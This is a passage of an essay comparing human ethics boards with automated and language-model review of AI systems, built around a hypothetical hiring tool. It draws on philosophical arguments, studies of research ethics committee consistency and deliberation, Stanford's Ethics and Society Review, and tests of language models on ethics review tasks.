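Rejected applicants may care less about who takes the blame than about why the company thought it acceptable to use the tool on them. In *The threat of algocracy*, Danaher (2016) turns this kind of complaint into an argument about political legitimacy. He uses "algocracy" to mean a situation in which algorithms limit people's opportunities to take part in and understand public decisions. He thinks opacity is at least as serious a problem as secrecy, because a government could publish every line of a program and still leave citizens unable to follow how the program reached a decision.

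Danaher models the argument on David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund accepts that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this alone gives them the right to rule, because the people subject to a decision are entitled to a justification they could reasonably accept. Danaher argues that, likewise, even if a program reliably gave better answers than officials, its decisions would not be legitimate if nobody could follow the reasons for them. He considers resisting such systems and accommodating them, but doubts that either will work without endangering other things people value in public decision-making.

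*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* gives a more precise diagnosis, which is that opacity makes a decision illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public, rather than by itself. For the hiring tool, the wrong might be that applicants could not appeal because nobody could tell them the grounds for the approval. A company could correct that by publishing its grounds and hearing appeals, even if the program's inner workings remained obscure. The paper also argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so standards of legitimacy for human government do not apply to them. Even if that is correct, the company still has duties of its own.

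The more awkward objection is that an appointed ethics board has little mandate either. Estlund's argument was originally about human experts. Corrêa and colleagues want a board with members from fields such as computer science, philosophy and law, and their expertise may well improve its decisions. But by Estlund's reasoning, expertise does not give them authority over job applicants who had no part in choosing them. Those applicants might not learn the board's reasons either, since an EPS board reports to the company that submitted the product, so the board could be as opaque to them as any program.

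A rule made by an elected legislature and applied by a program might have more democratic legitimacy than the case-by-case opinions of five appointees. But Danaher was writing about public bodies that can compel people to obey, and a private company does not need a vote to buy software. Its applicants can reasonably expect an explanation of its decisions and a way to challenge them.

So the argument from reasons leads to a power to overturn decisions, and it gives the people affected a right to invoke that power. Humanists International's *Humanists warn EU of AI monopolies, urge public ownership and human control* (2026) reports that, at a European Commission seminar in June 2026, the ethicist Dorothea Winter called for a stronger right to human review of AI decisions. A program could still make almost all the decisions under such a right, provided that people find out about them and somebody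 with authority will listen.

### Cases that the rules did not foresee

People who write general rules cannot foresee every case. Suppose a charity wants to use the hiring tool to find jobs for people who have spent years caring for relatives, so it sets the tool to rank applicants with career breaks higher. The questionnaire asks whether the tool treats these applicants differently. The charity truthfully answers yes, and the assessment program adds a point for harm. A board would see that the question was meant to protect the people the charity is trying to help.

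In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, Reuben Binns defends human discretion on similar grounds. He appeals to individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. An algorithm that learns from past cases has to generalise, so Binns thinks it cannot serve individual justice, whereas human judgement can. He was writing about decisions on individual people, but the charity's example suggests that generalising can also lead to unusual systems being misjudged.

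Binns acknowledges that discretion has a drawback, since consistency is also part of justice. If the board makes an exception for the charity, a recruitment agency with a similar scheme may reasonably expect one too, but it might get a different answer on a different day, with different members present. A board could also use the same discretion to favour a vendor it likes. Mökander lists procedural regularity and transparency among the ideas behind auditing AI systems, and applying a fixed rule is plainly more regular than having a board consider every case afresh.

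A board can recover some consistency by writing down why it made an exception and then changing the rule. The next version of the questionnaire could ask whether the different treatment helps or harms people with career breaks, and a program could then handle the second charity without human help. Unexpected cases will always arise, but people will need to decide each kind only the first time it appears.

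The charity's case is also stronger evidence against fixed scoring than against automation in general. A language model that read the charity's application could probably work out why the question did not work as intended, but testing would be needed to show whether it could do so reliably.

The argument does support letting people overturn results in cases that the rules fit badly. That power is of little use unless somebody spots those cases. Appeals would bring in the charity's case but few mistaken approvals, so people also have to examine some approvals.

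### Caring about the answer

The last and most far-reaching argument comes from the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation at which computers excel, from judgment, which requires a commitment to the world that the calculation is about. Someone with judgment cares whether their picture of a situation is true and takes responsibility for acting on it. Smith thought that the AI systems of the time could reckon but not judge, though he did not claim that only humans could ever judge.

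If a program wrongly rates the hiring tool's risk to parents as low, parents may lose work they needed. On Smith's view, nothing in the program is answerable to that fact, whereas a board member who gave the same rating might be deeply troubled by it.

The stake that Smith's argument requires is a concern to get the answer right for the people it affects, rather than something to lose personally. IRBs exclude members with a conflicting interest, and for the same reason a board member who owned shares in the hiring tool's vendor should not be trusted to judge it.

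A natural objection is that applicants need a good verdict and have little reason to care what lies behind it. A smoke alarm is useful even though it does not care about fires. A committed but muddled board could do more damage than an indifferent program that was usually right. Real boards also do not always meet Smith's standard. Members who approve the last item on a long agenda so that they can go home are hardly exercising judgment, so having people decide does not guarantee it.

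Smith's defenders could answer that people who care will look for dangers that nobody asked about. That may be true, but it is a claim about the quality of verdicts, and researchers can test it by comparing how many such dangers boards and programs find. Or they could make a claim that no comparison of error rates could refute, namely that caring matters in itself, because it is disrespectful to settle something so important to people without anybody having thought about them.

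If the second answer is right, people must decide every case, a conclusion that none of the other four arguments establishes. But most of its supporters would not want to go that far. Nearly every system affects somebody, and few people would insist that a board deliberate about each new spam filter. Corrêa and colleagues themselves say that a spam filter needs less ethical scrutiny than a self-driving car. If spam filters are exempt, the duty to deliberate has to depend on how much is at stake, and a company needs some way to tell which systems have enough at stake to require deliberation.

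### Decisions that are hard to undo

On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors drew roughly this line in a joint statement, published as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They suggest that lower-risk applications may move ahead faster, while high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse deployments need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. Corrêa and colleagues similarly insist that outsiders should run the ethical evaluation.

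The statement's summary does not specify whether oversight means deciding cases, setting rules or overturning results. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by an American nonprofit, shows why that matters with a hypothetical housing clerk who oversees a program that ranks applicants. She may change any placement, but she has forty minutes for 200 names, or twelve seconds each, and sees only a one-line reason beside each name. She cannot tell what the ranking left out, and the applicants have no way of telling her. As a result, she will probably change very few placements.

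The advisers' concern with reversibility also affects whether a board should decide cases itself or only have the power to overturn decisions. If the hiring tool keeps old applications for too long, a board that notices in November can order the company to delete them, which may end most of the harm. If the tool has wrongly turned people away since March, the board can switch it off but cannot give them back eight months of work, and other people now hold the jobs. A power to overturn works best when somebody can still correct the mistake. Otherwise, the board has to use the power before the company switches the tool on, which is almost the same work as deciding the case itself.

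## How reliable are human ethics boards?

If a company's ethics board has to decide on the hiring tool before anyone uses it, the company needs some idea beforehand of how well such boards decide. Ethical questions have no set of correct answers to check against, so researchers can't simply count a board's mistakes, but they can give several boards the same application and see whether they agree. The best-known tests of this kind involve medical research ethics committees, which have clearer rules and more practice than most AI ethics boards.

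### The same application, several committees

In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues followed 18 applications through three English committees in 2004 and 2005. One committee handled each application in the normal way and wrote to the applicant. The other two received an unmarked copy among their ordinary papers, though members may sometimes have guessed it was a dummy. A committee could accept the study, reject it, ask for changes or information before deciding, or rule that it was outside the committee's remit.

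All three committees gave the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications. On six others, two of the three agreed, and one application got three different decisions. When the committees agreed, they were mostly asking applicants for more, and only one of the 54 decisions was an outright acceptance. One committee rejected five applications, and the other two rejected two each.

Eleven out of 18 sounds respectable, but committees that usually give the same answer will often coincide by luck. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

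kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two boards review the same 100 hiring tools. Both approve 70, both refuse 10, and each approves 10 that the other refuses, so they agree on 80% of the tools. If each board had assigned its 80 approvals and 20 refusals at random, both would have approved about 64 tools (0.8 × 0.8) and both would have refused about 4 (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone would give 68% agreement, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

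In the English study, any two committees gave the same decision about 76% of the time, compared with the 66% expected by chance. Angell and colleagues counted the single acceptance as a request for changes. They reported a kappa of 0.286, which they thought could be called "slight" agreement. With so few applications, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.73, so the true agreement could be anything from no better than chance to fairly good.

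Kappa can also understate how reliable boards are when they rarely refuse anything. Two boards that each approved 95 of 100 tools and agreed on 92 would have a kappa of only about 0.16, because they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance. Angell and colleagues warn that the uneven split of decisions makes their own figure hard to interpret.

In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent the same application to 12 committees. The committees had agreed to take part in such an exercise, but their members did not know which application it was. The proposed trial would test whether premature babies should keep receiving milk during blood transfusions, since both practices were already in use in British hospitals. To recruit about 4,500 babies, the researchers planned to enrol every eligible baby unless a parent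 objected (opt-out consent).

Nine of the 12 committees approved the trial, and the other three refused because they considered opt-out consent invalid. A British study at several hospitals normally goes to one committee, so this trial would have had about a three in four chance of approval. Two committees picked at random from the 12 would have reached the same verdict only 59% of the time. The 12 may not be typical, as only 27 of the 88 committees invited had volunteered.

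Some of the early disagreement disappeared once the committees and the researchers talked. Initially, nine committees raised concerns about opt-out consent, 10 disliked a sentence telling parents that babies in the trial might face less risk than babies outside it, and one wanted a different information sheet. After the researchers replied and changed some of the wording, opt-out consent was the only remaining ground for refusal.

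Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, looked at the reasons behind the verdicts. They analysed the minutes of two exercises in which English committees reviewed the same study, then the minutes for Gale's trial. In the first exercise, nine of 15 committees asked for changes to a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections, and six rejected it. In the second, 15 of 20 committees asked for changes to a study of boxes meant to make it safer for babies to sleep beside their parents, and five rejected it.

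The minutes on the herbal trial contained 130 distinct concerns, but more than half the committees raised the same concern in only eight cases. No committee raised more than 37. Trace and Kolstoe calculated that widely shared concerns made up, on average, 23% of a committee's concerns about the herbal trial, 35% for the sleep boxes and 32% for Gale's trial. A low share isn't always bad, since a committee might be the only one to notice a real danger, but then all the others have missed it. Many of the unshared concerns were administrative, such as the wording of information sheets.

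The most worrying finding is that committees whose minutes recorded similar discussions reached different verdicts for no clear reason. But the minutes varied in quality, and in the first two exercises the committees knew they were being compared and could not question the researchers. Trace and Kolstoe think some of the rejections would have been different if the committees could have asked questions.

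Committees seem to agree more readily that a study may go ahead than on how it should proceed. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes a study that the committees at all 14 participating American hospitals approved without revision. Twelve hospitals used a quicker procedure, two took the study to the full board, and 11 required documented consent. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, found that no committee rejected a study of brain injuries that ran in 18 European countries. France and Hungary classed it as interventional, while 14 other countries classed it as purely observational. Approval took between one day and 535 days, depending on the centre. Differences in national law explain part of this variation. Still, two AI ethics boards that both approved the hiring tool might attach quite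 different conditions to it.

### When the verdict depends on the board

These results give advocates of automation a strong argument. If one board approves a file and another rejects it, the outcome depends on something other than the file. Whether job applicants are protected from a harmful tool then depends partly on luck. A fixed scoring rule always gives the same result for the same answers, although a language model may not.

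In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use that word for unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. They distinguish it from bias, a tendency to err in one direction, and show that the two add up:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the correct risk rating for a hiring tool is 50 out of 100, and four boards rate it 40, 50, 60 and 70. Their average rating is 55, so their bias is 5, which contributes 25 to the mean squared error. The spread of the ratings around 55, or noise, contributes 125, for a total of 150. A program that always answers 60 has twice the bias but no noise, so its error is 100, and on average it does better than a board picked at random. A program that always answers 65 has an error of 225 and does worse.

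So consistency can make up for some bias, but not an unlimited amount. Averaging the four boards' ratings also reduces noise. The average is 55, and its error of 25 is lower than either program's, but four boards have to rate the same tool.

The calculation assumes that a correct rating exists. Some ethical questions may have several defensible answers, in which case two boards can disagree without either being mistaken. Angell and colleagues distinguish differences in moral judgement, which might be unavoidable or even desirable, from undesirable differences caused by carelessness, irrationality or conflicting interests.

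Committees in the British exercises seem to have disagreed both about what the rules meant and about values. Those that reviewed the herbal trial interpreted the word "storage" in the law on human tissue differently, which a lawyer could probably have settled. On opt-out consent, one committee may put more weight on parents' explicit agreement, and another on getting a reliable answer about a bowel disease that kills about a third of the premature babies who develop it. More facts about the trial would not show which was right.

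When two boards disagree, one way to tell whether they overlooked something or have different values is to let each read the other's reasons. If a board then withdraws an objection, or adopts one it had missed, the disagreement came at least partly from an oversight. If both understand the other's case and still disagree, they probably have different values. Gale's trial tested this only partly, because the committees heard from the researchers but not from one another.

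Even reasonable differences in judgment can lead to unfair decisions. Two companies may legitimately set different standards for hiring software, but a vendor would have good grounds for complaint if its tool failed at one company only because two of its board's stricter members happened to attend that day. As in the charity's case, a written rule would help. Gale and colleagues similarly concluded that committees needed guidance on opt-out consent.

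Guidance would produce more agreement, but boards could still agree on the wrong decision. The officials who repeatedly reviewed the Tuskegee study, for example, consistently decided to continue it.

### What deliberation does to a decision

A board's defenders might reply that its strength is deliberation, the exchange of reasons before a decision, which no score can replace. Relying on groups also has some mathematical support. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote is more reliable than a single vote if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently. For example, if five board members each have a 70% chance of judging a tool correctly, their majority will be right about 84% of the time.

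A board's majority vote is more reliable than one member's judgment when each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. If each of five members independently has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right just 32% of the time. If all five rely on the same misleading summary from the vendor, their errors are not independent, and the majority may be little more reliable than a single member.

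Discussion can correct errors when somebody can show the others why an answer is right. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a well-known logic puzzle that most people get wrong. Of those working alone, 9% solved it, compared with about 75% of the small groups. A board could benefit in the same way if one member noticed that a vendor had miscalculated the gap between a system's results for men and women. Discussion may not help as much in deciding how large a gap to tolerate, because nobody can demonstrate the right answer.

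Group discussion works poorly when each member holds a different piece of the evidence. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of students to choose one of three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full information. When every member had all the information, more than four-fifths of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member received only some of the favourable facts about the best candidate. These groups had the same information between them, but they tended to discuss what everybody already knew, and fewer than a quarter chose the best candidate.

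Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of group decisions in which information was divided among the members. These groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Suppose all five members of an ethics board know that a hiring tool is fast and cheap. One also knows that it misreads foreign diplomas, another that it penalises career breaks, and a third that recruiters never change its rankings. Each might think their own worry too small to block the purchase, so the board could approve a tool it would have rejected if its members had discussed the three problems together.

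Discussion can also push people towards extremes. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) brought together small groups from two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and the other mostly conservative, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, the liberal groups were more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike. Board members who all start slightly in favour of a tool may finish their meeting more confident than their evidence warrants.

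These experiments used students and members of the public, who had less training than ethics board members and usually less at stake. Nobody can easily check how often the same things happen on real committees because, as Trace and Kolstoe point out, minutes do not show how a discussion developed or who took part. Even so, the findings suggest some easy precautions. Members can write down their verdicts and concerns before they meet, and the chair can ask each of them what they know that the others may not.

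### Who sits on the board

A board may overlook a harm because nobody on it has experienced anything similar. In *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Andrews (2022) objects that ethics panels usually include none of the people an AI system affects, so reviewers often cannot identify its full impact. Andrews also doubts that human involvement is enough to make a decision ethical, since people have made many unethical decisions throughout history. Andrews proposes keeping human review and adding measurable standards and monitoring.

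A company can change who sits on its ethics board, for instance by appointing a parent who has returned to work after a long break or a disabled person who has struggled with online applications. Medicine already has similar guidelines. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites international guidance that committees should include community members or representatives of patients' groups and, ideally, people who have taken part in research.

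Lay members of an ethics board may have little influence on its decisions. Tumilty and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that lay members often concentrate on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientists' opinions about everything else. Several of the studies described scientists and doctors dominating the discussion. In one comparison, non-scientists on research ethics committees thought they lacked expertise, while members of community advisory boards considered themselves experts on their own communities. How a board describes the job may therefore affect what its lay members contribute.

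Their silence would be especially harmful if they held information that nobody else had. The parent who had returned to work might be the only member who knew how applicants explain a career break on a form, and groups tend to neglect knowledge that only one member has. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) hints at a similar gap. Its analysis of the 54 letters about Angell's 18 applications found that the committees raised problems with informed consent most often and community considerations least often.

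Wider membership has limits too. One disabled member cannot speak for everyone with a disability, and a board of five cannot include every group that a hiring tool might harm, so the board would also have to consult people outside it. A more varied board might notice more harms, but its members might also disagree more often, which could make its verdicts less predictable.

### Carl Schneider's case against review boards

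In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), the legal scholar Carl Schneider argues that IRBs do more harm than good and that the United States should abandon them. In his view, they delay, distort and deter research that could save lives, while doing little that clearly protects participants. He also thinks they are bound to decide poorly, because they lack the expertise, clear principles, legal rules, effective procedures and accountability that good regulation needs.

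A fair amount of evidence supports the charge that ethics boards make poor decisions. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at large American medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but half the reviews did not compare the proposed study's risks with its benefits. Among studies that posed more than minimal risk, 21% of the reviews did not address ways to reduce it. It is hard to defend an ethics review that never weighs risks against benefits, though inconsistency alone might reflect reasonable differences.

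Attention to consent forms is useful if it helps people understand what they are agreeing to, but the changes boards ask for can be rather minor. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports that 35 IRBs, each of which handled one of two studies, asked for a total of 65 changes to consent documents, 23 of which concerned readability, syntax, usage or grammar.

Schneider's other claim, that participants would be no worse off without IRBs, is much harder to establish. Serious harm to participants may be rare partly because researchers know that a committee will read their plans, and drop dangerous ideas before submitting them. Committee minutes would not record those abandoned ideas. The main alternative to IRBs is to trust researchers and their institutions to judge themselves, and the scandals that led to IRBs showed that this can result in harm to participants.

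Defenders of ethics boards can't prove their case either. *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025) says there is still no strong evidence that complying with IRBs protects participants. Researchers have rarely looked for that evidence by studying participants themselves. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covered 198 papers on ethics review, of which more than half assessed the structures and protocols of committees and only seven studied research participants.

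Schneider has good support for his claim that IRBs often decide badly, but much less for his claim that people would be as safe without them. The trade-off may also be different for AI. Delaying a treatment can lead to deaths, whereas delaying a hiring tool by a month mainly takes up more of recruiters' time. But his list of what good regulation needs should worry a company with an AI ethics board, because the board may have fewer rules and less accountability than an IRB.

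### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has tried a different design for AI research. Its Ethics and Society Review examines the wider social effects that American IRBs must disregard (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). Researchers who apply for a grant from a large AI institute at the university cannot receive the money until they have completed the review.

Applicants write a statement, often about a page long, describing their project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They must also explain what principles should govern such work and how their design follows them. Bernstein and colleagues added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue it was unlikely.

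The institute first chooses, on merit, the proposals it would like to fund. At least two members of the review panel then read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a complementary perspective. Before the panel meets to discuss the most difficult cases, they write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, so the discussion does not influence their first judgements. The panel either recommends funding straight away or asks the researchers to respond. It can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

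In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from 10 of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported every proposal. On 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. Panellists most often raised harms to particular groups, followed by the need to involve a wider range of people in the design and the risk of misuse. The researchers had most often written about unrepresentative data.

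One team wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whose data the team would use, whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The panel recommended the project after the team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups of students, and work with experts on educational equity.

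Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 smaller projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, rising to 67% among those the panel had asked to respond. All of them were willing to submit to the review again, but 37% of those who had not had to respond to the panel would submit again only if the institute required it.

The interviews suggest that the review had a more modest effect. Researchers from 15 projects took part, and four could name something specific they had changed. One team was thinking of rebuilding its research around privacy. Six others expected the review to shape work that had barely begun, and five believed it had changed nothing.

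These are researchers' own accounts of what they felt or remembered, so they cannot show whether the projects became less harmful. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes before the review and had no comparison group. Twelve of the 35 lead researchers did not answer the survey, and some applicants had chosen the grant programme because it included an ethics review. People who hope for another grant may also be reluctant to criticise a process that controls funding. A stronger study would compare similar projects with and without the review, then check a few years later which promises the researchers had kept.

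The first-year evaluation did not test whether two panels would give the same proposal similar feedback. Bernstein and colleagues suspect the overall level of concern would be similar, but say somebody should test agreement on the specific problems. They also call the absence of community members an obvious limitation.

The review has since grown to cover more than 160 proposals and involve over 250 researchers, according to a submission to the National Science Foundation from scholars connected with it (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias was a concern in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, and worsening inequality in 60%. In one case, a team building a program to predict the toxicity of chemicals realised that someone could use it to design poisons. After consulting policymakers and other scientists, the team voluntarily returned to the panel for more help.

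That example is encouraging, but Stanford HAI gives no new figures on how many projects changed their design or whether the changes prevented harm. Growth has also made the work harder to sustain. Waeiss and colleagues, several of whom have helped to run the review, warn that assessing hundreds or thousands of proposals takes a lot of expert labour, and that a larger review could become a perfunctory checklist. In the first year, Bernstein and colleagues suggested that staff or junior researchers could screen proposals first, which they thought would spare the faculty panel about half of them.

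## Could a language model make the ethical judgement?

A university could use a language model instead of junior staff to screen hundreds of proposals. A company considering the hiring tool could go beyond screening and ask a model to list the harms the tool could cause, review the vendor's application as a board member would, or decide whether the company should use the tool at all. Researchers have tested models on all three tasks, though mostly with medical and academic cases rather than AI impact assessments.

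The results of these tests date quickly. Developers have since released better models than nearly all of those tested, so a failure from 2024 may be weak evidence of how the models a board could use now would perform. *EthicAlly* (2025), which describes a prototype that helps social scientists with research ethics, recommends repeating such tests whenever much more capable models become available.

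### Finding harms and drafting reports

Several tools already use language models to help designers think of harms. *RiskLens* (2026) explains that AHA! generates examples of how an AI system could hurt particular groups of people, and that ExploreGen suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. Farsight finds reports of past incidents that resemble a developer's description of a new product, then suggests uses, affected groups and harms that the developer can edit.

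RiskLens ranks past incidents by comparing specific features, such as how a product works and what its users see. A program that wrongly ranked tenants might therefore come up as a warning about the hiring tool because both rank people from documents, even if their descriptions share few words.

A list of possible harms can be useful even if many of them are wrong. A board member can dismiss a far-fetched harm in seconds, whereas a real harm that nobody thought of might affect thousands of applicants. Models may also catch things that people miss. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. GPT-4 could find certain flaws. These flaws were scientific errors, but an ethics board could run a similar experiment by hiding a known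 danger in an application.

Summaries need to be more accurate than lists, because busy board members may read the summary instead of the document. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o summarise Japanese clinical research documents ten times. Both models correctly described the research design and the risks and benefits to participants every time. GPT-4o described the study's aims and background with full accuracy eight times out of ten, and GPT-4 three times. One error was shortening "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab", which drops the letters that distinguish a near-copy of a cancer drug from the original.

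GPT-4o's answers depended heavily on its instructions. When the researchers specified which sections to read and how to present the results, it listed the same two benefits to participants in all ten trials. With an ordinary prompt, it listed between three and eight, including the protection of personal information, which is a safeguard rather than a reason to take part. A board that weighed the risks against eight supposed benefits might approve a study it would have refused with only two.

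One person assessed all the summaries, and Fukataki and colleagues had no verified reference answers to compare them with. They deliberately did not test whether the models could judge a study, leaving that for later research.

Models can also check documents against a standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* used 32 set questions to test whether the information sheets for six clinical trials met British standards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot, and found more departures from the guidance. All three models are now old. Checking documents is a promising use for models because a person can settle many disputed answers by looking at the sheet.

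### Reviewing an application

*Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a language model for each IRB. Developers would further train an existing model, first on the law and literature of research ethics, then on the board's own policies, minutes and past decisions. The model could also look up current documents before answering.

The board could use this model to check applications for missing information, write a preliminary report with a tentative assessment of risks and benefits, compare a proposed decision with earlier ones, and answer members' questions during a meeting. People would still make the difficult judgements and the final decision. But Seah, in an interview about *Chat-IRB?*, points out that a model could also supply the ethical analysis and a justification for approving or refusing a study, in which case people might contribute anything from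 almost nothing to a great deal.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues hope that training on past decisions will partly make up for a model's lack of empathy, because the people who made those decisions had empathy. Whether it does depends on how good the decisions were. The American boards that Lidz and colleagues studied were more likely to correct consent forms than to weigh risks against benefits, and a model trained on their decisions might well do the same. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that past reviews may contain biases and blind spots, and recommend regular audits.

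Part of their test would be to compare the model's answers with the board's earlier decisions on similar cases. This can show that the model imitates the board, but not that either is right. If the US Public Health Service had tested a model against its own reviews of the Tuskegee study, a model that objected to the study would have failed.

Critics doubt that training on a board's own records would be enough. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI* warns that even a purpose-built model may misapply rules or miss the context, for example by misjudging how dangerous a biological agent is or overlooking the psychological risks to trauma survivors. It accepts that people make mistakes too, but argues that this cannot justify tools that introduce more errors or different ones. The argument is sound for more errors, but different errors can be an advantage if the model works alongside people, because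 a second reviewer is most useful when they notice what the first one missed.

Critics also worry that for-profit IRBs might use language models to put efficiency first, according to *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025).

Kannan Sridharan and Gowri Sivaramakrishnan have carried out several tests of models as reviewers. In *Assessing the Decision-Making Capabilities of Artificial Intelligence Platforms* (2024), three AI systems worked through ten case studies about IRB work and recognised conflicts of interest, vulnerable participants and breaches of good clinical practice. In another early test, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe, four models each found several ethical issues in seven case studies but missed some important ones. Both studies concluded that the models still needed human oversight. Case studies may also be easier than real applications, where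 the worrying detail might be deep in a long document.

The closest comparison with a real committee comes from academic publishing. Journal editors can take ethical disputes to a forum run by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), where members give collective advice. In one case, a researcher wanted to remove his name from a published paper because the lead author had been banned from an organisation for misconduct. The forum advised encouraging him to keep his name on it, since his reason had nothing to do with the science.

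Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2026), in *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing*, gave 12 of the forum's cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored the replies from 1 to 5. Both models got full marks for offering advice that an editor could act on. They scored lowest on identifying the ethical issues, averaging 3.9 and 3.8, so an editor could receive clear instructions that address the wrong problem.

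Gemini's replies seriously disagreed with the forum's advice in 8% of cases, and DeepSeek's disagreed at least slightly in 16%. Both models' replies missed some points about law and copyright but included useful suggestions that the forum had not made, such as letting an author publish a statement dissociating themselves from a paper. The models probably performed less well than these results suggest, because the two researchers scored the replies themselves and the cases dated from 2020, so the forum's advice may have been in the models' training data.

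Research on a related task, grading conference abstracts, suggests that language models are most likely to disagree with people about the likely impact of research. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 160 research abstracts with the same marking scheme as 14 human reviewers. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, ChatGPT and Claude each scored 0.54 with the human reviewers on clarity. On likely impact, they scored only 0.27 and 0.31 respectively, and Gemini scored 0.04.

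An ethics review contains both kinds of question. Checking whether the vendor has explained its tests is like grading clarity, while judging the seriousness of an eight-point gap between men and women is more like grading impact. But the human reviewers may have disagreed with one another about impact, in which case no model could have agreed closely with all of them. Low agreement therefore does not show that the models graded impact badly.

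ICML 2026, the conference that Kim and colleagues studied, tried to leave judgement to people. Its rules let some reviewers use a model to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to assess the paper's strengths and weaknesses. In an anonymous survey, 36.5% of the reviewers under this policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. A board that wants models to help only with reading and writing may find that limit equally hard to enforce.

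### Advice that people prefer

Brian Cantwell Smith would deny that a program can judge at all without commitment to the people affected. Such a program may still give advice that people find as good as an expert's. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah in his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

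*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) ran a similar comparison with 20 dilemmas from the column and an older model, GPT-4. The study used dilemmas published after the model's release, so it could not repeat Appiah's answers from its training data, and gave it one of his replies to imitate so that style would matter less. The raters included members of the public, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy.

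When people rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, their ratings of GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ significantly. When people saw both pieces without knowing the sources, they chose GPT-4's in 57% of cases. The public chose it 59.6% of the time and the ethics experts 55.5%, but only 17 experts took part, and their preference could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that a model can write ethical advice that thoughtful people respect, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. It is much weaker evidence that the advice is right. The participants judged how useful the advice was to the person who asked, but someone else may have more to lose. If a manager asks whether to tell applicants about the hiring tool, a tactful reply that excuses saying nothing might seem very useful to the manager and still be unfair to the applicants.

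People's preferences also depend on things other than the advice itself. In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues gave 642 people the same texts but showed only some of them where each piece of advice came from. Among those who saw the sources, 53.2% chose Appiah's advice, compared with 46.3% of those who did not.

An ethical dilemma, unlike a logic puzzle, usually has no proof that readers can check, so a persuasive mistake may look much like good advice.

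### Wording and priorities

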